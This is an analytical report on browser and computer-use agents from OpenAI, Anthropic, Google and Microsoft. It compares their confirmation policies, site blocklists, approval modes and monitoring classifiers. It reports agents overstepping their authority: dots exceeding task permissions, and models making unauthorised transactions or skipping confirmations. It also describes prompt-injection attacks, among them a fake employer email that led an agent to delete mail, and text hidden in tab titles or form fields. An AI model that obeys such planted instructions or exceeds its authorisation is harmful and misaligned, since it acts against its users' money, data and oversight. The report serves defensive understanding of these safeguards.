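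These limits did not change while Atlas existed. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, a help page from June 2026, repeats the launch list almost word for word. By then users could also write their own standing instructions for the agent, including when it had to stop for approval.

Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would close on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the company's desktop app and Chrome extension, and listed downloads and account login among the improvements. OpenAI had restricted downloads as a safety measure in October 2025.

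OpenAI also replaced most of the other Atlas limits with user permission. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can now read the screen, click and type in any desktop application the user allows. The desktop app still has something close to logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the app's browser is separate from the user's Chrome profile and has none of its cookies, although the user can sign in to sites there. The Chrome extension, by contrast, works with the user's existing sessions.

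### Who decides when the agent asks

OpenAI had trained its earlier agents on a single policy about when to ask for confirmation, so changing the policy meant changing the model. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI trained the model to follow a written policy instead. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes two levels of policy. The first is OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions, which the model receives in its standing instructions, and the second is a further policy that developers can adapt to their software.

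OpenAI can now correct the policy quickly, without training a new model. It can loosen the policy just as quickly, and users would see no new model name or system card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says developers can set confirmation policies to suit "different levels of risk tolerance". OpenAI could also have let ordinary users customise the policy, for example to make it stricter, but did not offer this at launch.

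OpenAI introduced a new confirmation test with GPT-5.4 and has kept its three categories since. The most complete set of results, in the card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, covers seven models:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
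| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

After the move to a written policy, GPT-5.4 was as reliable in this test as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.5 kept the same two-level arrangement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra then failed to ask first in about one in 50 financial transactions. This fell short of the perfect score that OpenAI had reported for the o3 version of Operator, ChatGPT agent and several later models, though the difference could be chance, because OpenAI does not give the size of the test.

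The test measures only recall, so it does not show how often a model interrupts unnecessarily. OpenAI did count unnecessary requests for confirmation when it prepared GPT-5.4, but in a separate check based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It is therefore unclear how much a model with these scores interrupts users of the computer-use agent.

### How much depends on the written policy

For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a harder test that comes closer to separating the model from the product around it. The model worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and web applications. The tasks were deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the rate of harmful outcomes with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions. For unauthorised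 transactions, the results were:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the written policy prevented more than four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. Their caution with money therefore came largely from the product's instructions, and most of it would disappear if someone ran the same models without them. Astra without the policy did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with it. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions as well as to follow the policy, and much more of its caution appears to be part of the model.

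The policy was also less useful against some other harms. It more than halved the rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra leaked data, but it made no real difference for Astra, which leaked data in 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much a safety score depends on the test. It asked before 98% of financial transactions in the ordinary confirmation test, but in the harder test it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases with the policy in place. Even Astra, with the policy, did so in about one case in 23. The two tests measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the harder test may be closer to the situation of a user with a messy inbox and several similar suppliers.

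According to OpenAI's guidance for developers, Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Operator's users would recognise this drawback of Astra's caution. OpenAI supplies sample instructions that developers can use to adjust this behaviour.

### The cloud browser, from July to November 2026

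ChatGPT agent's most direct successor is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer tasks. Like Operator, it runs on OpenAI's computers, but it began with stricter limits than Operator ever had. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could use only public pages. It could not accept a password, sign in to a site or complete a payment, and it stopped if a task required any of these.

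The ban on signing in lasted less than two months. In August, Notebookcheck noted that the browser could now use sites with a login, although OpenAI's documentation had recently ruled this out. Users had good reason to want the change. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, for example, spent a good part of each week checking visitor statistics and podcast sponsorships on sites that required a login.

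OpenAI replaced the ban with a new way to sign in. The agent pauses and shows a form, which sends the username and password to the remote browser without passing them through the model. This protects the password more thoroughly than a takeover, because a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the form appears, and the user can inspect the site's address before filling it in. As with Operator, though, the agent can use the signed-in session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

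By November 2026, the limit on payments had changed in the same way. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists making a payment among the actions that the user must confirm in the chat. In July, an agent asked to pay an electricity bill would have stopped at the supplier's sign-in page. By November, it could sign in, find the amount due and ask the user to approve the payment, if the supplier's site allowed it.

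Users also decide which sites the cloud browser may open. By default, it asks before visiting a new site. In a second setting, ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. A third setting lets it open every site, but OpenAI advises against using it. None of these settings removes the confirmation before a payment. Employers have gained similar controls over OpenAI's agents. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that Astra was off by default for enterprise customers at launch, and that administrators can limit sites, applications and downloads and decide when a person must confirm an action.

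The help page does not mention watch mode. It says that a task can continue after users close the computer or turn off the phone, and that the agent will pause if it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. That is hard to reconcile with the old rule, under which the agent stopped on a bank's site as soon as the user looked away. The old ChatGPT agent help page still described watch mode in September 2026, but below a notice that the product was no longer available. OpenAI seems to have let watch mode end with the products that used it, and to rely instead on confirmations at particular moments.

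It is less clear whether the ban on account transfers still applies. ChatGPT agent's card is the last of these to give a refusal rate for them. The computer-use sections of the GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards report only how often the models ask for confirmation before a financial transaction, which OpenAI's current rules for developers also require. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions in the cloud browser, so the models may still decline transfers. But it does not name transfers among those actions, so a customer cannot tell from the help page whether the agent would refuse one or ask for approval.

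### Agents without a watcher

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot may follow up on an email at night or handle a recurring task for months, so nobody could watch all of its work. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the model's instructions than the equivalent policy has in Codex, its coding agent.

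In a safeguard called auto-review, a second model now checks certain actions before the agent takes them and can block them, including spending money without sufficient approval. OpenAI tested the reviewer on deliberately difficult examples and found that it performed well overall, but somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Agents are also most likely to go ahead without asking in these unclear cases.

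OpenAI's testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and confirmations, including when a user had told the agent never to ask for permission. OpenAI revised the written policy, and the changes resolved the problems in the selected scenarios it retested. In a separate test, OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious emails, including some designed to divert payments, and none succeeded.

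Dots had more trouble keeping track of what they were allowed to do. In another test, OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. Dots exceeded their authority in 8.6% of runs when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as moderate and found no severe ones.

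## Claude in Chrome: from blocked banking sites to a permission prompt

The browser extension that Anthropic began testing in August 2025 could not open financial sites, whereas OpenAI's Operator could work on them while the user watched. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced this block with a permission prompt. Around the same time, it made its rule on purchases stricter. Claude could previously buy things with the user's approval, but Anthropic's permissions guide now forbids all purchases. Other Anthropic pages still describe the older rule.

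### The pilot and its blocked sites

The extension, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome, adds a side panel to the user's own browser. From this panel, Claude can read pages, click, type and fill in forms, using whatever accounts the user is signed in to.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which cost up to $200 a month according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). Anthropic blocked Claude from high-risk site categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude also had to ask before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also advised testers to avoid sites with legal or medical information, but did not list those among the blocked categories.

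According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the trial began on 26 August and reached 10,000 users by 16 September, all Max subscribers by 24 November, and every paid plan by 18 December. Banking sites stayed blocked throughout the trial.

### What the attack tests measure

Anthropic's main reason for caution was prompt injection. Before the pilot, its testers tried 123 attacks across 29 scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded when Claude had no special safeguards. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up and said no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the pilot's safeguards, Claude recognised that email as a likely phishing attempt, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell to 11.2%.

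Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for fewer approvals. Some of the successful attacks might have failed in the ordinary mode, where a user could have declined an odd request. But 11.2% was a high rate for an agent in a signed-in browser. If each attack independently had that chance of success, an agent that met ten attacks would have about a 70% chance of falling for at least one. The block on banking sites limited what a successful attack could reach.

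A second test used four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as instructions placed in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not publish how many attacks the test included, and zero successes in a small test would be weak evidence that such attacks no longer work.

Anthropic has published much lower figures since then, but on different tests:

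| Published | Model | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Not named | Four browser-specific types | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| By July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Combinations of known techniques | Not given | Under 0.08% |
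| By late August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| By late August 2026 | Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |

The 11.2% and under-0.08% figures come from different attacks on different models, so the drop between them doesn't establish a 140-fold improvement. The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. With the best safeguards of November 2025, it let through 1.4% of the attacks in that month's test and 16.7% of those in the 2026 test. The 2026 attacks were harder, and Anthropic had also changed some of the test conditions, including how long the model could reason.

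According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company replaced its first test because it could no longer measure progress. None of the attacks in that test still succeeded against the newest models, even without the extra safeguards. On the harder test that replaced it, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against Fable 5 with all safeguards on. Anthropic checked these by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

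Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they help separate the model's effect from that of the product around it. In the November 2025 test, Anthropic ran the older Sonnet 4 model with both the original and the improved safeguards. The improved safeguards cut the success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 lowered it only a little further, to 1.4%. Most of that early progress therefore came from the product, so another company running the same model would not have had it automatically.

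By 2026, the model itself had become more resistant to attacks. Without safeguards, 3.8% of the harder attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 17.6% against Opus 4.5. This improvement should carry over at least partly to other software. Two safeguards built into the product reduced the rate from 3.8% to zero: detectors that scan web content before Claude acts on it, and a classifier that checks Claude's actions.

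A model that resists every attack in its developer's own test may still be vulnerable to others. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. But in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

### How the extension looks up a site

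Anthropic enforces its site rules in the extension, with a list that it keeps on its own server. The programmer sshh12 (2026), in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, describes how this worked in a version of the extension from around 1 March 2026. The extension sends the site's domain, such as the name of a bank followed by ".com", to Anthropic's server. The server replies with one of these categories:

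- **Category 0:** Anthropic places no special restriction on the site.
- **Categories 1 and 2:** the extension blocks the site and shows a notice in place of the page.
- **Category 3:** Claude must always ask, and the user cannot choose "always allow".
- **Blocked by the organisation:** the user's employer has ruled the site out.

This account leaves out how categories 1 and 2 differ and which sites belong to each. It comes from one person's reading of one version, and Anthropic may have changed the system since.

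The extension loads each site's category from the server and stores it for only five minutes, so Anthropic can change the category without training a new model or releasing a new version of the extension. The change would reach most users within minutes, and the extension's version number would not show it. The same probably applies to Claude's standing instructions, which the extension also loads from the server.

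This lets Anthropic block a site for everyone almost immediately if it discovers that criminals are using the site to attack browser agents. But Anthropic can unblock a whole category of sites just as quickly, so a user who checked the rules in January cannot assume that they still apply in June.

The extension also checks that the page is still on the original domain before Claude clicks, types or fills in a form. If the page has switched to another site, the extension blocks the action. Without this check, permission for a harmless site could carry over to a sensitive one.

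Anthropic has since added a second browser, built into its desktop app. According to Anthropic, it has the same blocklist for high-risk sites and the same permission prompts as the extension. The blocklist does not cover software that other companies build around Claude.

### When Claude gained access to banks

Claude in Chrome still blocked banking sites on 7 February 2026, so the change to a permission prompt came no earlier than that date. A copy of Anthropic's help pages from that day, which the GitHub user thedavidyoungblood preserved in *CLAUDE-in-CHROME_MONOfile_LLMs-txt_CopyPasta_DOCS.md*, lists blocks on banking and other financial services, investment and trading platforms, cryptocurrency exchanges, and adult and pirated content. The banking block had been in place for more than five months by then.

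Travis Media's independent review *Claude for Chrome* (2026), online by 21 July, reported that adult and pirated-content sites were blocked outright but that financial sites needed the user's explicit permission. Anthropic therefore made the change between 7 February and 21 July 2026. Its safety article of November 2026 describes the same arrangement.

The release notes do not narrow down the date of the change. A copy from 5 March 2026 ends with the entry for 18 December 2025 and does not mention banking access. This is only weak evidence that the change came later, because the notes mostly cover features and wider availability, and Anthropic could have moved banks to another category without adding an entry.

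The software for such a move was already in place. The February help pages mention sites on which Claude needs approval for every action, and the March code has a category for them, category 3. Anthropic may simply have moved banks there from a blocked category, but it has not confirmed this.

How often a user must approve access to a banking site depends on whether that guess is right. In the March code, nobody could permanently approve a category 3 site. But Anthropic's current permissions guide lists "always allow" as an option in its section on sites that need approval for every action. If that option appears for banks, a single click could remove most later prompts.

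Another Anthropic page still describes the old rule. As of 5 December 2026, *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* said that a site might fail to open because Claude blocks financial services, banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges by default. The February copy has the same sentence, so Anthropic probably forgot to update it. The safety article is more likely to be correct, because Anthropic rewrote the article's list of blocked sites and the July review matches it. But the reviewer may have relied on the article, and does not report trying to open a bank's site.

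Anthropic has not explained why it let Claude into financial sites. Better resistance to attacks may have made the company more willing. Its safety article reported in February that known attack techniques succeeded about 1% of the time, and by July the figure was under 0.08%. Customers also had an obvious use for the change, since an agent needs to open a bank's site to download a statement or check whether an invoice has arrived.

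The prompt protects the user less than the block did, and how much less depends on the task. In Anthropic's example of the to-do list with hidden text, the extension would once have blocked the bank's site. Now the user sees a request to open the site and should find it suspicious, because a to-do list has nothing to do with banking. If the user had asked Claude to sort out the household budget, the same request would look normal.

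### Purchases, trades, accounts and deletions

Opening a site is only the first step, and Anthropic has separate rules for what Claude may do there. The permissions guide sorts actions into those that need the user's explicit permission and those that Claude may not take even with it. Anthropic has moved several actions between these lists:

| Action | 7 February 2026 | 2 and 30 August 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
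|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and financial transactions | With permission | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Creating accounts | With permission | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Investment trades | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Permanent deletion | On both lists | Prohibited | With permission |
| Entering sensitive information | With permission | With permission | With permission |
| Handling sensitive card or ID data | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

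Only the ban on trades and the rules on sensitive data stayed the same in all these versions. The rules on purchases and account creation became stricter between February and August. On 30 August, Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletion, which includes emptying the trash and deleting emails, but by 12 November Claude needed only the user's permission.

In February 2026, Claude could not open a bank's site to pay a user's electricity bill, but it could pay on the supplier's site if the user approved and the supplier already had a card on file. Under the November guide, Claude is not allowed to pay on either site.

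Other Anthropic pages do not support such a strict reading. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from August 2026, says that Claude "still asks" before making a purchase. In late November, the product page, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, similarly said that purchases, financial actions and anything irreversible wait for the user. That sentence appears under a heading about Claude asking before sensitive actions, so most readers would conclude that Claude can buy something once they agree. It could also mean that Claude fills the basket and leaves the last click to the user, which would be compatible with the ban.

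Anthropic's safety article has a similar conflict over sensitive data. It lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, but elsewhere it gives entering sensitive information as an example of an action that needs confirmation, as does the permissions guide. The ban was already in the article in February, so it may be another leftover. Users who rely on the ban could be surprised when Claude offers to type in their personal details.

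The March code had separate permissions for opening a page, reading it, clicking, typing and uploading an image, but sshh12 lists none for purchases. The permission system would therefore have handled the button that completes an order like any other click on a site. The rule on purchases probably depended on Claude recognising what the button did, through its training or its standing instructions.

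Anthropic's February warning supports this. The company told users who turned approvals off that Claude "should" still ask before purchases and permanent deletions, but said it could not guarantee this because of the nature of language models. Anthropic has not published a recall figure for these task rules comparable to the confirmation rates in OpenAI's system cards, so it is hard to judge how often Claude breaks them.

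### Three ways of approving actions

In February 2026, users chose between two modes, "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". By 2 August, Anthropic had renamed both and added a third between them.

**Manually approve** works differently in the older and newer side panels. In the older panel, Claude proposes a plan with the sites it will visit and the steps it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works alone, but asks before visiting other sites, downloading a file or entering sensitive information. The newer panel runs a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. Claude asks before each action in this panel, and the user can allow the action once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse.

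With **Automatically approve**, Claude keeps working while a classifier compares its actions with the user's request. If the user asks Claude to reply to some emails and Claude tries to forward the inbox to a stranger, the classifier should block the action. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking at every step.

With **Skip all approvals**, Claude does not pause for approval, and no automatic check reviews what it does. Anthropic recommends this only to users who completely trust everything involved in the task, including the sites and files.

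The November guide adds that four kinds of action need explicit permission in every mode: changing permissions settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information, and deleting something permanently. Purchases, account creation and trades remain prohibited in every mode. But the guide also says Claude doesn't pause to ask in the third mode, and it doesn't explain how this fits with the permission requirement. Claude may therefore not pause before a deletion when users skip approvals.

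By 30 August 2026, the newer panel approved actions automatically by default, whereas in March the extension's code asked by default before acting on a new site. A user who never opens the settings now relies much more on the classifier and much less on their own attention. That could be an improvement, because people who have to approve every click soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic still advises users to watch closely, or switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages in their name or important files.

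The classifier looks for actions that don't match the request, so it may not stop Claude from making a purchase that the user asked for, even though the guide prohibits purchases. It could also miss an attack in which the request itself is fake. According to Travis Media, the security company Manifold Security found in May 2026 that a malicious extension in the same browser could start Claude tasks without the user. The flaw had still not been fixed in mid-July. Users who had kept approvals on would still have seen a confirmation screen, but the flaw's severity rating rose from high to critical for users who had turned them off.

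Anthropic has published the classifier's results against attacks, but its announcement of the feature gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often automatic approval interrupts or blocks a harmless task. In August, the extra checks also counted toward the user's usage limit, which gave heavy users a reason to skip them. The November guide no longer mentions that the checks count toward the limit.

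### Employers and health data

On 18 December 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to its Team and Enterprise plans and let employers set their own site lists. An administrator can block individual sites in addition to Anthropic's default categories, or limit Claude to an allowlist. These lists apply to both the extension and the browser in the desktop app. Anthropic recommends starting with a short allowlist and adding to it as the organisation gains experience.

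The lists belong to the organisation's account, so they would not apply to an employee who used the extension through a different account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes a separate Chrome policy that restricts which organisation the extension can be used with. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can also limit the extension to certain job roles.

Anthropic has reversed the default for Enterprise plans. In February 2026, the extension was off until an administrator enabled it, and this was still the rule when Anthropic announced the new side panel in August. By 1 November, it was on unless the organisation had already disabled it. If an Enterprise administrator has never looked at the settings, staff may therefore have access to an agent with no blocklist other than Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not notify employees when an administrator enables the extension.

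Organisations that handle patients' health information, which is protected by the US law HIPAA, can turn on a much stricter HIPAA configuration for their Claude account. The extension then stays off until the account's owner enables it. Even after that, Claude cannot open any site until the owner approves specific ones or changes the general policy. For other customers, Claude can by default open every site except those that Anthropic blocks or puts behind a prompt.

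Anthropic's agreement with these customers on handling protected health data does not cover Claude in Chrome, even when the extension is enabled, and the company recommends against using it on pages with regulated data. Software enforces the limit on sites, but if the owner approves a hospital's records system, the only remaining safeguard is Anthropic's advice not to use the extension there.

Anthropic's handling of screenshots is one reason for caution. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. The automatic safety check can also include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Customers can't use Anthropic's zero-retention option with the extension. Limiting which sites Claude can open keeps pages from other sites out of the screenshots, and it also protects against hijacking.

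The browser in the desktop app reduces another risk by starting without the user's logins, much like the logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas. Users can import cookies from their ordinary browser so that sites open signed in. Cookie import is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers and off for organisations that have enabled HIPAA. If an administrator later turns it off, cookies already imported remain until they expire or the user clears them.

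### Passwords and accounts that only advice protects

Claude is not supposed to handle sensitive data, so Anthropic connected it to the password manager 1Password, which fills in logins on the page itself. The password and any one-time code never enter Claude's context. OpenAI later added a similar sign-in form to its cloud browser. The 1Password connection currently requires a Mac and several pieces of software, and it is off by default for organisations. As with OpenAI's sign-in methods, the agent can still use the account after login, so the site list, approval prompts and action classifier matter just as much then.

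For government, health and work accounts, Anthropic relies mostly on advice to the user. Its safety article advises keeping healthcare and government accounts, as well as banking ones, out of Claude's browser profile. It also strongly advises against using Claude to process medical information, handle legal documents or open work accounts with sensitive company data. None of these is among the blocked sites. An employer can block them for its staff, but someone with a personal subscription can generally ask Claude to work on a tax return or a patient portal, subject to the usual approvals.

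Anthropic made the same division in the pilot, when it blocked banks but only advised against using the extension on legal and medical sites. It now treats banks more like those sites, although banks still have their own prompt. The difference in treatment does not simply follow the size of the possible harm, since a wrong entry on a benefits form or a leaked diagnosis can be harder to put right than a mistaken card payment. A category for everything sensitive would also be hard to define, because almost any work tool can contain confidential data, and blocking all of them would leave the extension with few uses.

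Users can turn part of the advice into a technical limit by following Anthropic's recommendation to use a separate Chrome profile that is not signed in to any sensitive account. This keeps Claude out of those accounts regardless of how Anthropic has categorized the site or which approval mode is on.

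## Browser agents from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity

Google's agent in Chrome, like Claude in Chrome, works in the user's own signed-in browser. Anthropic sorts sites into fixed categories and treats each category the same way whatever the user asks for. Google also keeps a fixed list of banking and health sites, but for each request it limits the agent to the sites the task needs. Microsoft's agent in Edge starts from a list of widely trusted sites, and Perplexity's browser, Comet, relies mainly on asking the user before risky steps.

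### When Chrome's agent stops for the user

Google published its security design in December 2025 and released the agent, called auto browse, the following month. In Parker's account of the design, Chrome checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, such as those handling banking transactions or personal medical information. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens one of these sites and the user's permission before Google Password Manager signs it in to any site. The model has no direct access to stored passwords.

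Purchases and messages are harder to catch because they can happen on any site. Google relies on classifiers to recognise them, and the agent should then either ask for permission or leave the step to the user. *The new era of browsing*, Google's launch announcement, allows for either option, but 9to5Google (2026) reported that at launch people had to press the buy button themselves when shopping, and the post button on social media.

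The help page for the feature, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, gives a fuller list as of August 2026. The user may have to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent aims to ask before it:

- starts a task
- sends a message
- changes the user's data
- submits a web form
- schedules an event
- opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data.

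Under these rules, an agent paying an electricity bill would ask the user before opening the bank's site, then fill in the payee and amount and leave the final approval to the user.

Google warns that Gemini, the model behind the agent, might complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. Google does not say how often either error happens. It holds users responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

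The help page uses the same cautious wording for banking and health sites, although Parker described a firm requirement for them. The wording may just be general caution, since the model doesn't have to use judgment to look up an address in a list. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", but it describes no feature like OpenAI's watch mode to enforce that advice, and 9to5Google noted that users can visit other sites while the agent works.

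These rules hardly changed during 2026. The April version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the same three takeovers and all the same confirmations except the one for starting a task. By August, Google had added that confirmation and a plan that lets users check beforehand whether Gemini has understood the request and which personal details it will use. Even with a plan, Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with them.

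Google had also connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent that draws on the user's apps, chats and signed-in sites. Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. It can work in the user's Chrome or in a remote browser, where the user has to take over whenever a site requires a login. If the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Spark may carry on in the remote browser or with another tool. Only the Stop button in Spark's text box cancels the whole task.

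### A second model that reviews each action

The model that plans the agent's steps has to read web pages, so planted text can mislead it. Google therefore added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. The critic checks only whether the action serves the user's goal, and it receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page content.

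In Google's illustration, the planning model proposes adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. If the user asked for a T-shirt, the critic approves and Chrome performs the click. If the planning model instead proposes forwarding the user's email, the critic should reject the action and send back feedback, and the planning model would then try another route. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user.

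This separation is the design's main strength. A hostile review on the shop's page cannot instruct the critic directly because the critic never receives it. The drawback is that the critic has less information. It can identify forwarding email as unrelated to buying a shirt, but it may not detect that the planning model has picked the wrong shirt or relied on a dishonest seller, because both actions look like shopping.

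Another classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planning model runs, and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Google tests all these defences with automated attacks on specially built sites, and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker does not report how often the attacks succeed, so there is no figure for Chrome to compare with those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

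### Confinement by task

Google's design also restricts where the agent can go. For each task, a component Google calls a gating function sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. All other sites are off limits. Like the critic, the gating function receives no untrusted page content, so nothing written on a web page can influence which sites it allows.

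Suppose a user asks the agent to find a well-reviewed black T-shirt and put it in the cart at a particular shop. The agent needs access to the shop's site and probably to a site with clothing reviews. The table compares what the agent could reach under Google's full design and under only a fixed blocklist of adult and gambling sites.

| Page | Fixed blocklist | Confinement to the T-shirt task |
|---|---|---|
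| The shop | Open | Read, click and type |
| The review site | Open | Read only |
| An unrelated advert embedded in the shop's page | Visible | Hidden from the model |
| The user's webmail | Open | Closed |
| A gambling site | Closed | Closed |

The difference matters most for webmail. If a planted review tells the agent to open the user's inbox and copy a message into a form, the blocklist won't stop it, because webmail sites are legitimate and widely used. Under confinement, Chrome should refuse to open the inbox because the agent doesn't need it to add a shirt to a cart. Confinement also covers sites that the people who maintain blocklists don't know about.

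When the user next asks the agent to find a hotel booking in the inbox, the agent can open the webmail but not the shop. A gambling site on the blocklist stays closed for both tasks, and would stay closed even if the user asked the agent to place a bet. Confinement alone would open the site for that request, because the request makes it relevant. Confinement mainly protects users from hostile pages and from the agent straying to unrelated sites. A company that wants to stop users from doing something also needs a blocklist or a task refusal. Google has separate safeguards meant to recognise prohibited requests.

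The two methods also fail differently, because gating depends on a judgment about what is relevant to the task. If the shirt shop had emailed the user a discount code, the inbox would be relevant. The gating function might wrongly keep the agent out, or it might let the agent in and expose every other message. Relevance is even harder to judge when the request is vague. "Sort out my household budget" could justify opening a bank account, an inbox, a tax account and several shops, and gating would then restrict the agent very little.

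It also does not prevent harm within a permitted site. The agent could still put ten shirts in the cart, and the user would have to notice at the payment step.

Once the gating function has decided, however, the browser can enforce the decision without relying on the model to comply. For example, it can withhold the content of an unrelated advert from the model. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome also allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

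Google's first version of this design tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type, and Parker does not explain how it treated pages the agent only needed to read. The August 2026 help page confirms that the agent keeps to relevant sites and actions, but not whether Google has since added the read-only list. Protections involving the review site and the advert in the table may therefore be weaker in practice than in the design.

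The critic, the gating function and the list of sensitive sites are all part of Chrome, so a developer would not get them with the separate computer-use model that Google offers for other software. As of May 2026, Google had published policies that let workplace administrators allow or block sites, but auto browse was not yet available to the accounts they managed.

### Microsoft: a list of trusted sites, with exceptions

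Microsoft released its agent, Actions in Edge, as an opt-in preview on 23 October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), the default setting, Balanced, limited the agent to a curated list of sites unless the user approved others. Another setting, Strict, required the user to approve every site.

By August 2026, Microsoft had renamed the feature Browse with Copilot and was offering it to US subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium. *Browse with Copilot*, a Microsoft help page from that month, describes a third setting, Light, which lets Copilot work on most sites without asking and which Microsoft labels the least secure. Users could also add sites to their own allowlist or blocklist, and when Copilot asked about a new site, they could approve it once or permanently.

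For the T-shirt task, Balanced would let Copilot use a large, well-known retailer without asking but make it stop before using a small independent one. This is almost the reverse of Google's approach, because the list reflects how familiar a site is, regardless of what the user wants. A popular site can still contain a hostile review or be the wrong place for the task.

Microsoft covers part of that gap with a relevance check. A second model checks for signs that the agent has drifted from its task, and if it finds them, Copilot asks the user whether to continue. In Microsoft's example, which may well be a false alarm, Copilot pauses because Wikipedia might be unrelated to the request. Google's critic can reject an action by itself, whereas Microsoft leaves the decision to the user, who can easily correct a false alarm.

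Users cannot override some limits. Edge blocks Copilot from adult and gambling sites. Microsoft's SmartScreen service blocks sites it has confirmed as scams or sources of malware, and Copilot cannot click past the warning. Microsoft says it can block a newly confirmed scam site for all Edge users within minutes and update its list of sites unsafe for Copilot within hours. Like changes to Anthropic's list, these updates don't require a new model.

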